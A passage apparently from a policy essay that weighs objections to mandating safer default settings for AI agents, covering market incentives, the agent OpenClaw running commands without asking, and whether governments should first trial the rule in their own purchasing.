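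Opponents of a mandate can also argue that the market will fix the problem. Bengio and colleagues report that doubts about agents' reliability and security have become a barrier to adoption, which gives vendors a commercial reason to offer better defaults. But OpenClaw runs commands without asking, and they describe it and its derivatives as the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. Distrust probably deters cautious businesses more than it deters people at home. Bengio and colleagues add that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

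Finally, a legislature could wait for better evidence of harm. Waiting was harmful with databases, because a new default rarely changed the copies people already had. It may do less harm with agents, since most vendors update them constantly and could tighten the settings on old copies as well as new ones, if they were willing to interrupt tasks that customers rely on. A government that is unsure about the workspace condition could therefore try it in its own purchasing for a year or two, and publish how many tasks failed and how many permissions its staff granted.
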